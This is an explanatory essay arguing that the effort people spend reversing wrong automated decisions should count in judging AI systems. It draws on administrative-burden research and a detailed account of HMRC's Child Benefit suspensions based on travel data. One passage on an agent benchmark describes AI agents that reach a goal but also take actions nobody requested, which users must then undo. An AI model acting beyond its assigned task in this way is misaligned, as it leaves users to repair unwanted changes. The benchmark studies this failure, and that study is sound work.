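# The burden of correcting AI errors as a measure of system performance

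## What is the burden of correction, and why does accuracy miss it?

Government agencies, insurers, online platforms and employers use automated systems to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions for staff to approve. A system may stop a benefit payment, take down a post, refuse to cover a treatment or match a face to a photograph in a police file. Some of these decisions are wrong, and reversing them takes work. Much of that work falls on the affected person, who may never have chosen to use the system. The burden of correction is the time, persistence and documentation the affected person needs to get the decision reversed.

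The phrase "burden of correction" is a description, and no standard metric has that name. The proposal is that anyone judging a deployed AI system should count this burden as part of its performance, along with its error rate. Many of the best-documented cases involve AI only in a loose sense. They rely on fixed rules or on data matching, in which a program compares two sets of records and flags the differences, and officials usually carry out some of the steps. It therefore matters in each case which steps a machine took and which a person took.

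### What an error rate counts

An error rate is the share of a stated set of decisions that are wrong, so it depends on which set is chosen. Suppose an agency's software handles 10,000 benefit claims and refuses 1,000 of them. If 200 of the refusals are wrong and every approval is right, the error rate is 2% for all claims and 20% for refusals. Both figures are correct, but a reader can make little use of either without knowing which set it covers.

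A benchmark produces such figures by running different systems on a shared set of tasks with reference answers, so that people can compare their scores. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, adds that a score applies to a practical matter only if the matter's task, scale and documents resemble those in the benchmark. But even a benchmark that met this condition perfectly would normally end once the output was marked right or wrong, so it would not measure the work people must do after an error, such as getting their money back.

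Suppose a second agency handles the same number of claims, 10,000, and also wrongly refuses 200. At the first agency, a claimant phones, a clerk sees the mistake on the screen, and payment starts the next day. This takes the claimant ten minutes. At the second, the claimant has to write in, wait, track down wage slips from three former employers and write again, which takes six hours of work over five months without the money. If everyone saw the process through, the first agency's claimants would spend about 33 hours in total and the second's 1,200. The numbers are invented, but both agencies have the same 2% error rate, so that rate can't be used to tell them apart.

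*AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves), sorts their failures into types and lists the typical recovery for each. If an agent misread a detail of the request without causing external harm, a short edit is enough. If it missed the core of the task, someone has to run the task again. If it reached the goal but also did something nobody requested, the user may have to reverse an action in the outside world and coordinate with other people to do it. A plain count of failures would weight these equally.

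*AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a review of 774 AI cases, contrasts face recognition for unlocking a phone, where software checks a face against saved data, with face recognition in police surveillance, where poor light and odd camera angles make errors more common. The review uses this contrast to explain a difference in accuracy, but the consequences of an error surely differ more. If a phone fails to unlock, its owner types a passcode. After officers acted on a mistaken match by face recognition software, US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old woman in Tennessee in July 2025, and she spent six months in jail, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

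Williams, drawing on risk analysis, improves on the bare error rate by splitting failure into how often it happens, how severe it is and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. Repair could perhaps be counted under severity, but the scheme doesn't require evaluators to look for it there, and an error that is mild in itself can still be miserable to undo.

### Time, persistence, documentation

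Time is the most obvious part of the burden, and it has two meanings that are easily confused. Suppose a bank's fraud filter wrongly blocks a customer's card on a Saturday. The customer spends forty minutes on hold, and the card works again on Monday. The forty minutes are the customer's labour, and the two days are the time to correction, which runs from when a wrong decision takes effect to when its effects are undone.

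Persistence is the number of attempts a person has to make, and the willingness to try again after being refused or ignored. Suppose a camera misreads a number plate and a driver receives someone else's parking fine. The driver writes to contest it, gets a standard refusal, writes again and wins. This may take half an hour in total, but a driver who took the first refusal as final would have paid the fine.

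Documentation is the evidence the person has to provide. Suppose a phone company's credit check mixes up a customer with someone of the same name, and the company asks for a passport and two utility bills. This is easy for someone who keeps household papers, but a lodger whose landlord pays the bills may have no bills to send, however much time and determination they have.

The definition's three parts leave no obvious place for fear, shame or money spent on a lawyer. Research on administrative burden, the wider study of the difficulties people face when dealing with institutions, separates psychological costs such as fear and shame from learning and compliance costs.

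### From notice to repair

A program that compares benefit records with employers' payroll reports might, for example, attribute another woman's wages to a claimant with a similar name. An official sees the resulting flag and stops the claimant's benefit.

The claimant first has to notice that the money has stopped and realise that somebody made a mistake. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981), a classic of the sociology of law, divides the path to a dispute into naming (seeing that one has suffered an injury), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking that party for a remedy). Its example is shipyard workers who assumed that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath, and who could not make a claim until they saw the breathlessness as a disease. The claimant may likewise assume that the rules have changed,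 or that she filled in a form badly. The paper argues that only a small fraction of injuries ever become disputes and that most people drop out at these early stages. It relies on studies from the 1970s, so the proportions may not carry over to automated decisions. The measurement problem does carry over, because the operator (the agency or company that runs the system and decides how people can challenge it) receives no complaint from people who drop out before claiming.

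The affected person then has to contact the operator. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), on the European Union's data protection law, describes what an operator should provide at this point: a complaints portal or something similar, no needless bureaucratic hurdles, reasonable response times, and access to someone with the power to change the decision. The affected person still has to exercise the right alone. Some people give up in the phone queue or while waiting for an answer. Felstiner and colleagues were willing to count delay as a rejection when the claimant interprets it as resistance.

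Then she needs evidence. Her letter may say that her income is too high and that she can reapply when it falls. Computer scientists call this kind of advice algorithmic recourse. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) notes that such advice assumes the decision was correct, so it doesn't help her. She has to show that the wages belong to someone else, and she may have no way to see the payroll record that the program matched to her. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, treats it as a separate failure when a person receives a clear explanation but cannot check it. Sometimes the operator wants proof of something for which people have few records. When the UK tax authority suspended Child Benefit because of faulty travel data, parents had to show that they had never moved abroad.

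If she gets that far, someone reviews the case. An appeal here means any formal request to have a decision reviewed, including an internal complaint. Stewart lists two ways this stage can fail. There may be no body to hear the appeal, or its reviewers may follow no stated criteria. Operators usually start counting at this stage. The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, and the overturn rate is the share of decided appeals that change the original decision, fully or partly. If 60 of the 1,000 people refused by the invented agency appeal, and the agency changes its decision in 45 cases, the appeal rate is 6% and the overturn rate is 75%. Neither is an error rate, and at least 155 of the original 200 wrong refusals still stand.

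The agency then reverses its decision, but the time to correction continues. The agency still owes the claimant several months of payments, she may have fallen behind on rent, and the false wages may still be in the record when next month's match runs. Stewart gives the example of a bureau that admits an error and never updates its file. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes a worse case. Police in Jacksonville arrested an innocent man after a face recognition match. The affair cost him $45,000, and a court ordered him separated from his daughter. The police report stayed up after he had won and a judge had ordered its removal, so his time to correction was still running.

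People can leave at any of these points while the wrong decision stands. This is called abandonment, and it includes people who never start. Abandonment would distort the simplest measure of the burden, the average time successful appellants spent, because people who found the process impossible would be missing from it. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents recover from errors, has the same gap. It reports the work needed to reach a first correction only for runs that reached one, although it separately scores whether the correction happened and whether a later action undid it.

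### Who errs and who repairs

Three parties may end up doing the work of correction. The first is the affected person. The second is the operator's staff, who answer the calls, reopen the files and patch the records. Saxena and colleagues note that workers in several fields have taken on extra repair work because of erroneous outputs. The third is the user who fixes a model's draft, such as a lawyer who checks the citations in a brief that a chatbot wrote.

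*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) includes advice for designers to weigh the benefit of a feature against the effort of correcting it, and never to rely on corrections to make up for poor results. The stated reason is that people will abandon a feature if doing the task themselves looks easier. That pressure on designers is missing for the affected person. A benefit claimant can't take her claim to another tax authority the way a writer can switch off a bad autocorrect.

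The work that staff and users do to correct errors is also much easier to measure because it happens in systems that keep logs, while nobody logs the time a claimant spends looking for wage slips. NIST, the US standards agency, lists time to response and time to repair among the software quality figures that organisations should collect. For drafts, Williams suggests recording rework and the share of output that a reviewer accepts unaltered, but warns that a high share may only mean the reviewer is lenient. *SecondChance* can count an agent's extra calls, its tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) and a simulated user's turns.

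The proposal is mainly concerned with the affected person, whose work is also the most likely to go unrecorded. An operator can make its own figures look better by shifting work onto that person. If it closes a phone line and requires letters, staff hours per case may well fall while claimants' hours rise.

### The case for counting it, and a first doubt

An accuracy score counts an error that takes a minute to fix the same as one that takes a year. An agency that bought on accuracy alone would choose a system that gets 1.8% of decisions wrong and has no working appeal over one that gets 2% wrong but has a clerk who answers the phone. Most people affected by these decisions would probably prefer the second system.

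There is a little evidence that people value being able to challenge a decision for more than its use in fixing errors. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between descriptions whose features the researchers vary. If participants valued an appeal only as a way to fix mistakes, they should have valued it more when the hiring system made more of them. But its value barely changed as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%. This evidence is suggestive at best, because even the lowest error rate was far from zero, so participants could still have wanted an appeal to fix errors at every rate, and they were only choosing between descriptions. We also can't infer much from people wanting an appeal to exist about how much work they would put up with to use it.

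Official guidance covers only part of the burden of correction. NIST's playbook for managing AI risk calls for appeals of system outcomes to feed into evaluation metrics, and suggests analysing the type, rate and results of appeal requests. These suggested actions don't include recording the hours or papers an appeal took. Benchmarks cover even less. For *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) had coders review 16 benchmarks and found that only one, Common Ground, substantively measures "repair burden", by which they mean who does the work of noticing and correcting misunderstandings. Common Ground tests a person and an AI working together on a task, so the person doing the repair is a user.

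The first objection to the proposal is that the burden of correction comes from the institution and has little to do with the model. The agency chose how many people answer the phone and which documents to demand, so on this view the developers of a matching program should not lose marks for a backlog in the appeals office. Payne's report attributes the wrongful arrests to a lack of investigative rigour as well as faulty use of the software, and a better algorithm would not have got that police report taken down.

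I think the doubt is correct about models but weaker about deployed systems. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe two medical deployments of the same model. One returns the model's first answer to a question about a drug interaction, while the other makes the model ask about current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Testing the model alone therefore can't establish how either deployment behaves. Accuracy also depends on deployment. A matching program's error rate in use depends heavily on the records an agency feeds into it, yet few people would call that rate irrelevant to the system's performance. The software's design also affects the burden of correction. A clerk can check a flag if the program stores which payroll record triggered it, but the claimant has to track down the record if the program stores only a score. Still, an agency could halve the burden by hiring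 ten more people to answer the phones, without changing the software. Whether the AI system would then be performing better depends on whether the agency's staff count as part of it.

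## What does research on administrative burden show?

Researchers who study administrative burden seldom have to decide whether an office's staff count as part of its system, because they study the burden of dealing with the office as a whole. For a claimant, that may include filling in an online form, waiting for a clerk and then getting a letter from a computer. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divide this burden into learning, compliance and psychological costs, and much later work uses the same categories. They were mostly thinking of people who apply for public services, but each cost has a counterpart for someone who challenges an automated decision.

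### The three costs

Learning costs come from finding out about a service and working out whether it applies to you. Someone who has never claimed food assistance has to discover that it exists and that she may qualify. A person whose assistance has just stopped already knows this, but she needs to find out why it stopped, whether the reason is wrong, which office can change the decision and the deadline for asking.

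Compliance costs are the work of following the rules, such as completing forms, supplying proof and answering an official's further demands. Most of the burden of correcting AI errors is of this kind. Suppose a courier has to send a delivery app a selfie, and the app suspends his account because its face-matching software fails to recognise him. He uploads his driving licence, learns three days later that the photo was blurred and uploads it again, still unable to work.

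Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the loss of control over one's own affairs. Moynihan and colleagues observe that people claiming benefits may have to produce the kind of evidence the state otherwise demands of suspected lawbreakers. People whom software has flagged for fraud actually are suspects, so these costs are probably higher for them than for ordinary applicants. The costs can also make people give up, so a measure that ignores them will miss one cause of abandonment.

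### Sludge and its neighbours

Researchers in several traditions study similar problems under different names. *Burdens, Sludge, Ordeals, Red Tape, Oh My!* (Madsen, Mikkelsen and Moynihan, 2020) compares four of these concepts on criteria that include how objective each one is and whether it involves deliberate design. Red tape researchers have traditionally studied rules from employees' point of view, and their main definition excludes any rule with a legitimate purpose. Ordeals, a term from economics, are hassles meant to deter people who don't really need help. Sludge comes from behavioural economics, where Richard Thaler described it in 2018 as the bad counterpart of the "nudge", a gentle push towards a good choice.

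*Sludge Audits* (Sunstein, 2020) defines sludge as excessive or unjustified friction that makes it hard for people to get what they want. Sludge is bad by definition, whereas an administrative burden may be justified. A bank that asks for identification before changing a customer's details imposes a burden, but most customers would want this check because without it a thief could redirect their wages with one phone call. It would be sludge if the bank asked for the same passport three times because its departments don't share files.

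The burden of correction includes both justified and excessive effort, and in that respect it is closer to administrative burden than to sludge. People will disagree about how much of it is excessive, but they can only debate this once someone has recorded the total. However, administrative burden research is mainly about the state, while many automated decisions come from insurers and platforms. Sunstein's examples of sludge include phone companies and television subscriptions.

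### Small burdens, large effects

In one of the clearest experiments, described by Sunstein, Tasoff and Letzler gave participants 30 days to mail in a form for a payment. Participants put their own chance of doing so at about 80%, but 31% did. The researchers told another group that fewer than a third of similar people had sent the form, and gave a further group two reminders. Neither step changed what people did. When the researchers dropped a page that people had to print out and sign, the rate rose to about 54%. Participants' predictions stayed near 80% even then, so they did not foresee how much the extra page would affect them. Officials who add such a page to an appeal form may not foresee its effect either.

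Reminders have worked in other settings. The US tax authority writes to people who seem eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low earners, but have not claimed it. According to Moynihan and colleagues, these letters increased take-up among them by 41%, and a field experiment found that further reminders brought in more claims, particularly when the letters were simple. Reminders probably helped here because many eligible people did not know about the credit (43% in surveys), whereas everyone in the rebate experiment knew about the payment. A letter can remove the burden of learning about a benefit, but it doesn't reduce the paperwork. If this holds for appeals, telling people about their right to appeal will help those who didn't know of it but do little for those who are struggling with the documents.

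The closure of Social Security offices in the United States created a natural experiment, because it made help with disability claims harder to get without changing who was entitled to benefits. Moynihan reports in *Is economics changing its mind about administrative burdens?* that Deshpande and Li found a bigger loss of access among people with more severe disabilities and less education. This is the opposite of what we would expect if hassle mainly put off people with little need.

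Comparisons between whole programmes also suggest that burden reduces take-up, though they are harder to interpret. Take-up is close to 100% for Social Security pensions and about two-thirds for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, where applicants have to prove that they are poor enough. Take-up of cash welfare for families fell from about 80% to about half after the reforms of the 1990s, but those reforms changed much more than the paperwork, so burden may not explain the whole fall.

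The Incidental Economist's *U.S. health care costs a lot, and not just in money* summarises a survey of 4,155 insured US adults under 65, led by Michael Anne Kyle. The survey covered five tasks: booking appointments, getting information, obtaining prior authorisation (an insurer's approval before treatment), sorting out bills and sorting out premiums. Over the previous year, 73% of respondents had done at least one of these, and 24.4% had delayed or gone without care because of one. In a separate survey from the same year, 26% of insured adults said that they or a family member had put off care because of its cost. Respondents to Kyle's survey judged the cause themselves, and some may have blamed paperwork for a delay that had several causes. Billing and premium problems often start with a mistake, but the 24.4% also includes people who couldn't get through to book an appointment.

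*Administrative Burden Associated with Cost-Related Delays in Care in U.S. Cancer Patients* examines only payment tasks. Patients who did more of these tasks had about one and a half times the odds of delaying or forgoing care because of cost, after the researchers adjusted for age, race, education and estimated out-of-pocket spending. But patients in deeper financial trouble probably had both more payment tasks and more delays, and this kind of comparison can't fully separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of the financial trouble.

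In the British experiment closest to correcting an error, Martin, Delaney and Doyle (2022), in *Everyday Administrative Burdens and Inequality*, showed 2,243 adults two imaginary situations, claiming a government benefit and claiming a refund on a phone bill. Each participant was randomly shown either an easy version with a short form or a harder one. For the refund, the harder version added complexity or a delay. People said they were less likely to complete the harder versions, although there was money to gain, and the effect was larger for people in poor health. *The Distributive Effects of Administrative Burdens on Decision-Making*, which reports the same experiment, says the design was registered in advance. The experiment measured only intentions. In the rebate experiment, intentions did not respond to the extra page at all, so a harder refund process could well deter more people than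 the British answers suggest.

### Who bears more of it

Most of the evidence indicates that people in poor health or short of money have a harder time with administrative tasks. Moynihan calls this a Catch-22, because the people who most need help are the least able to complete the process for getting it. Completing it takes education, money, health, a flexible job, a reliable phone and friends who know the system. In the US health survey, disabled people had almost three times the odds of having administrative tasks, and higher odds of delaying or missing care because of them. People with higher incomes had about half the odds of delayed or missed care.

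For *Experiences of Administrative Burden in Context*, Baekgaard, Martin and Petersen (2025) surveyed 10,106 people in Denmark, Mexico, South Korea, the UK and the US. People in poor health, on low incomes or from ethnic minorities reported spending more time on administrative tasks. Older people and those with an immigrant background reported spending less. They may have had an easier time, or they may never have claimed things they were entitled to, and we can't tell which from the hours alone. Martin and colleagues raise a similar concern about their British data, where the people with the worst experiences may have avoided the tasks altogether.

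*Do Vulnerable Citizens (Really) Perceive Higher Bureaucracy Costs?* (Vogel, Dahlweg and Hattke, 2025) challenges the usual view that they do, using official German data on more than 10,000 encounters between citizens and public offices. The data supported that view for only one psychological cost, a feeling of discrimination. German offices may treat people more evenly than American ones. But a survey of encounters includes only people who had one, so it would miss someone too ill to start.

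*Administrative Burden in Citizen-State Interactions*, a review of 119 articles and working papers, concludes that burdens have real consequences and fall unequally. However, Baekgaard and colleagues note that 82% of the empirical studies in the review used data from the United States, Western Europe or Australia.

The average burden of correction could therefore hide large differences between people. Suppose contesting a decision takes a healthy graduate one hour and a sick person with no computer nine hours. The average is five hours, which is far from the time either of them spends.

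### How researchers and governments measure burden

The oldest official figures come from the US Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires federal agencies to estimate how long their forms take. An agency multiplies the time per form by the number of people who fill it in, and the government publishes the yearly totals as "burden hours". Sunstein gives 9.78 billion hours for 2015, more than half of them for the Treasury, which collects taxes. Martin and colleagues cite a later figure of over 11 billion.

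The totals show roughly where the paperwork is, but they are the agencies' own estimates and can change even when people's workload stays the same. Sunstein notes that a large drop in 2010 came mainly from agencies reassessing existing burdens. The totals also leave out time spent waiting in line, which is not paperwork but may be most of the burden for someone trying to correct an error.

European governments often use the Standard Cost Model, mainly to estimate what regulation costs businesses. An official breaks a rule into tasks, such as finding the figures and filling in the return. For each task, the official multiplies the time it takes by an hourly rate, the number of businesses and how often each has to do it. The model assumes a normally efficient business. If an agency applied it to appeals and assumed a normally efficient claimant, it would estimate the cost for someone who has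 her papers in order and credit on her phone, and it would leave out stress.

A sludge audit is broader and looser. Sunstein wants institutions to review their existing burdens regularly, choose the least burdensome way of reaching each goal and check that the benefits justify the burden. An audit may be a full cost-benefit analysis or a rough judgement of whether the burden is proportionate to the benefits. *Measuring Administrative Friction* (Atzori, 2025) argues that existing definitions and audit models are vague and hard to put into practice. It proposes a framework based on transaction costs, the economist's term for what it takes to arrange and carry out an exchange.

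To illustrate what an audit might find, Sunstein supposes that a fast-track airport security programme saves 20 minutes on each of 20 million trips a year. He puts the saving at roughly 400 million hours, worth at least $1 billion at $27 an hour. But the correct total is 400 million minutes, or about 6.7 million hours, worth about $180 million. The programme may still be a good one, but the error is a reason to publish the inputs of such estimates along with the totals.

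An audit is also useful only if someone wants to act on it. Sunstein points out that friction in a complaints process can save a company money even when the complaints are justified, so managers might use an audit only to confirm that the friction is saving them money.

Records of waits and contacts avoid some of this guesswork because they don't rely on memory. A phone system can log how long a caller was on hold and how often the same number called back, and a case file has dates. These records are much weaker measures of learning and psychological costs, and they leave out work done at home.

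Baekgaard and colleagues also tried to measure this work with a time-use survey. They asked people how often they had done each listed task in the past month and how long it usually took, then multiplied the two. Across the five countries, people spent an average of 7.6 hours a month on tasks related to health, benefits, care and tax combined. Americans who had dealt with benefits spent 7.3 hours a month on them, compared with 3.9 in Denmark.

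Estimates of time spent on administrative work depend heavily on which tasks researchers list and how they ask about them. In one survey, people in the UK who had done any of the listed tasks averaged 8 hours a month. Martin and colleagues had earlier estimated about an hour a day, or 30 hours a month, for Britain. Their survey also covered bills, shopping and savings, which took up the most time, and it asked some questions about the previous day, which people may remember better. Lucie Martin worked on both surveys, so a difference in the researchers' outlooks is unlikely to explain the gap.

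Baekgaard and colleagues also asked how people felt while doing these tasks. In all five countries, people reported more positive than negative emotion on average. Feelings were worst for tasks involving benefits and tax, and women and people in poor health felt worse than others. These averages cover all contacts in each area, so they don't show how people feel when contesting a mistake.

Other surveys ask people directly how burdensome something was. One short scale was tested on 3,819 people, nearly all of them SNAP users. Its single-item version asks how easy or difficult the person's latest experience was overall. The three-item version has a question for each cost, covering how hard it was to find information, how hard the paperwork and interviews were, and how frustrated the person felt.

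The developers found that the three answers go together and that people in poor health or short of money report more burden, as expected from earlier research. However, background factors of this sort explain only about a tenth of the differences in scores. Scores on the one-question and three-question versions correlate at 0.76, so an operator with room for only one question would lose fairly little. The developers also report a perfect statistical fit for the three-question version, but this is weak evidence because a model with one underlying factor and three questions will fit almost any data perfectly.

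The respondents came from an online panel, so they were at ease with computers, and the questions were about applying for or renewing SNAP. The developers meant the wording to be adaptable, and "applying" could easily be changed to "appealing". But an operator that sends the survey at the end of an appeal will miss people who gave up halfway. It also won't learn from an answer like "somewhat difficult" how many hours the appeal took.

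*Development of a scale to measure perceived administrative burden* describes a scale for people who have never used the programme in question. The scale is useful for studying public opinion but can't show what affected people experience. In cancer care, where patients deal with billing disputes as well as prior authorisation, *Characterizing and Addressing the Financial, Time, and Administrative Burdens of Cancer* concludes that there is no gold-standard tool.

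### What AI changes

Automation can add to administrative burden when it makes or prepares decisions. According to a 2020 Human Rights Watch report cited by Martin and colleagues, automation in the UK welfare system led to unpredictable payments and a good deal of worry. Because the system moved online, claimants without a computer also had to wait for a public one.

Newer research has examined whether AI could reduce administrative burden by helping claimants. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set up OpenAI's GPT-4o as an assistant for SNAP applicants, with the official policy manual as its main reference. The assistant answered questions and took no part in decisions. They then interviewed ten people who had each had at least one application rejected, which makes the study unusually relevant to the burden of correction.

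The interviewees described rejection letters too vague to act on, phone waits of several hours and benefit calculations they could not check. Some had reapplied without knowing what had gone wrong the first time. They thought the assistant could explain a rejection in plain language and help with an appeal, and several liked being able to ask questions without feeling judged. One said a caseworker had falsely recorded an income of tens of thousands of dollars, and expected an AI to be more neutral.

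The interviewees also expected the assistant to create new work. One would have phoned the office to double-check its answers, so she would have had to wait in the queue again. Others wanted to know where their data would go, or feared losing caseworkers who suggest another document when the lease is missing. Five of the ten accepted the assistant's answers without checking them. If it gave the wrong deadline for an appeal, people like them could miss the chance to appeal.

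These are expectations formed in an hour-long interview, and the rebate experiment shows how badly people can predict how they will deal with paperwork. Jo and colleagues recruited through a Reddit forum, and nine of the ten interviewees had a bachelor's or professional degree, so the sample contains few of the people who struggle most. GPT-4o is well behind current models, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes, though a claimant would still find it hard to tell which answers were wrong. On a five-point scale, the interviewees expected the assistant to help more with learning costs (3.9) than with compliance costs (3.5). With ten people the gap could easily be chance, but it makes sense, because an assistant can explain a letter in seconds but can't make the office reply sooner.

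### From applying to correcting an error

Most of this research is about people who apply for something or renew it. Some of it should carry over to challenges with little change. An appeal form takes as long to fill in as a claim form, and the phone queue is no shorter. Inertia also discourages both applications and challenges. Moynihan and colleagues note that people tend to overvalue the status quo and put off effort even when it would benefit them. After a wrong refusal, the status quo is the refusal, which stands if the person does nothing.

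The share of people who give up on correcting an error may differ from the share of eligible people who never apply. It could be lower, because someone whose monthly payment has just stopped knows exactly what it was worth and may fight harder than someone who has never received it. But correcting an error may also be harder than applying. An applicant usually has to prove facts about her own life, while a person contesting a false match may have to disprove a record she has never seen, and do so while short of the money in dispute. Which of these differences matters more probably varies from one system to another, and we can't learn it from take-up studies.

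Abandonment is also harder to count. Researchers can use income and household data to estimate how many people qualify for a benefit, then compare that with the number who receive it. They have no such estimate of how many people have received a wrong decision unless someone has rechecked the decisions.

The reasons for imposing a burden also differ between applications and appeals. Sunstein explains that application forms help keep out people who don't qualify, and that any office has to choose between missing some eligible people and paying some ineligible ones. An appeals office has a similar problem, since some of the people who contest a decision are wrong. But an agency that stopped a payment because of its own records often already has the documents that would show the mistake, so it has less reason to make the claimant find them.

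The rebate experiment could easily be repeated on real appeals. An agency could drop one required document from its appeal form for a randomly chosen half of the people it refuses. If more people in that half appealed and won, and a check of their files confirmed that they should have won, the requirement had been keeping people with good cases from getting their decisions corrected.

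## What does it take to reverse a wrong benefit decision?

In the autumn of 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), came close to running that experiment by accident. It had stopped Child Benefit for thousands of families because of travel data that was often misleading, and was asking them for several kinds of documents. In late October, with most cases still open, it began letting parents confirm their eligibility by phone. It made the change for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group. But the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, investigated, and its report *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) makes it possible to follow the burden of correction through almost every stage.

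### From a flight booking to a stopped payment

About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, which at 2026–27 rates is worth £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. A family can claim for a newborn and have no more contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so payments may continue for years if the parents move abroad without reporting it. To find these families, HMRC asked the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, to compare Child Benefit records with airline data and return the names of claimants who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

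The airline data had known gaps. It consisted mainly of details that passengers supply before they travel, so it included people who then cancelled or missed the flight. It also covered only flights, which meant a family who flew to France and took the ferry home appeared never to have come back. So did people who flew out of Northern Ireland and returned across the land border from Ireland.

HMRC knew that the data could not prove where anyone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first looked up each match in Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll tax records and dropped the case if the person was still working in the UK. That removed 527 of 4,183 matches. HMRC stopped payments in the other 3,656 cases, asked for proof of residence and eventually classed 61% of these claimants as ineligible. It judged the pilot a success because the rate in its other Child Benefit checks was 50%.

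HMRC then changed the process before the first full rollout in August 2025. The experienced staff were not available in time, and HMRC considered the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff it used instead. It therefore moved the check to the end of the enquiry, long after payments had stopped. It also wrote a much longer letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Staff agreed both changes at a workshop, and nobody formally assessed the risks. In a third, unplanned change, the Home Office searched five years of travel instead of one, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Some claimants came under suspicion because of absences that predated their child's birth.

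HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making. It said that computers produced the matches, while staff opened the enquiries, suspended the payments by hand and judged the evidence. That may well be accurate, and it could matter a good deal in law. But the checks that remained before suspension, such as whether the claimant had died or was a crown servant posted abroad, removed only about 5% of matches. Without the payroll check, staff had little evidence beyond the match itself, and in the busiest week they opened 5,240 enquiries.

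### Proving that you never left

Parents learned of the enquiry from a letter saying their payments had already stopped, and they had a month to reply. The letter about travel to Europe had 14 pages and more than 70 questions, 27 of them about the claimant's partner, while the letter for other destinations had six pages. HMRC had not tested the longer version. It could not tell the auditors how many people received it, but believes most did.

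The process called for tickets for the return journey, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a patient summary from a family doctor as evidence. A claimant can download bank statements, but the school and the doctor have to agree to write something. Asking for tickets made little sense when people hadn't travelled. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one affected family had turned back when their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

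The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes this work for three fathers. Michael Boylan's family had flown to France and come home by ferry. They spent a whole day printing bank statements and arranging other papers, and he did not expect their overworked doctor's surgery to produce a letter. James Willis had been to Ireland for his sister's funeral and had to find the boarding passes. His two-year-old son had been well since January, so there was no recent appointment to show. HMRC told him reinstatement could take up to ten weeks once it had his documents. At current rates, a family with two children would go without about £450 over ten weeks.

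Simon Pilbrow, who had spent five days in Vienna, pointed out that he worked at Tesco and that HMRC could see this in its own payroll records. He refused to collect the documents and asked to speak to a manager. Journalists tend to find people who are angry enough to talk, so we can't judge from these accounts what a typical case involved. They do show that some of the demands were very hard to meet, even for people who clearly qualified.

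### The fixes, and an error rate that moved

HMRC learned of the problem largely because people phoned. It handled 132 calls about the scheme in the week of 15 September and 3,205 in the week of 27 October. At the end of October it stopped opening new enquiries. It apologised, gave claimants four more weeks to respond and offered compensation to those who could show financial loss or distress.

HMRC also ran a simplified payroll check on the cases it had already opened. By mid-November it had automatically reinstated 5,327 payments as a result, accounting for 38% of all the claimants it eventually cleared. HMRC had always held the records that cleared these claimants. Others could now confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents.

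By April 2026 HMRC had found that 59% of the 23,794 claimants whose payments it had suspended were eligible and 38% were not. The remaining cases were still open. Of the 14,156 eligible claimants, 5,327 were cleared by payroll records and 8,829 were confirmed by HMRC in other ways. The National Audit Office's shorter summary gives the number of eligible claimants with suspended payments as "over 8000". That figure seems to leave out the payroll group, whose payments HMRC had also suspended.

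In the pilot, by comparison, 39% of suspensions were wrong. Among everyone whose match HMRC investigated, including those the payroll check removed beforehand, the share found ineligible fell from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the rollout. HMRC initially said this was because people could now confirm their eligibility by phone. It added that the simplified payroll check was less robust than the original and favoured the claimant. The National Audit Office agrees that phone confirmation probably lowered the standard of evidence.

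Under this explanation, the 38% may be too low because some people who had emigrated told a call handler that they still lived in the UK and kept a benefit they had no right to, or the 54% may be too high because some eligible people failed to supply the documents the pilot required. HMRC ended the benefit of anyone who didn't respond, and the published outcomes don't list these cases separately, so a parent who never saw the letter was presumably recorded as a correct detection. The Detail reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal. Of the 628 rollout cases still open in April 2026, 507 involved people who had asked HMRC to reconsider its initial finding that they were ineligible.

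There are other possible causes. The rollout searched a longer period of travel, which probably brought in more people who had done nothing wrong. HMRC also revised its estimate of the share of suspensions that were wrong, from 71% in January 2026 to about 60% in March. HMRC could narrow down the cause by checking where a random sample of the people who never replied had been living. Until someone does this, the reported error rate depends partly on how hard it was to prove an error, and an operator can lower the rate by asking for more documents.

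### What HMRC did not measure

During the rollout, HMRC tracked how many claims were compliant and how much money it had saved. It estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. Based on the pilot, it had projected a return of about £14 for every pound spent, while the Treasury usually expects at least £3. That ratio compares the fraud and error prevented with spending on counter-fraud work, so it doesn't include the day the Boylans spent printing.

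HMRC could not say how long, on average, it took to reinstate a payment. It said that cases open and close on a rolling basis and that it had no data on the time taken. But it could still calculate an average if each file records when payment stopped and when it resumed. HMRC completed 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, but these figures don't show how long people waited. A parent who lost the benefit in August and one who lost it in late October both count in the 76% if HMRC cleared them on the same day in November. HMRC opened the last of these enquiries in October, so the remaining 7%, or about 1,000 eligible families, were still waiting for a decision after at least two months.

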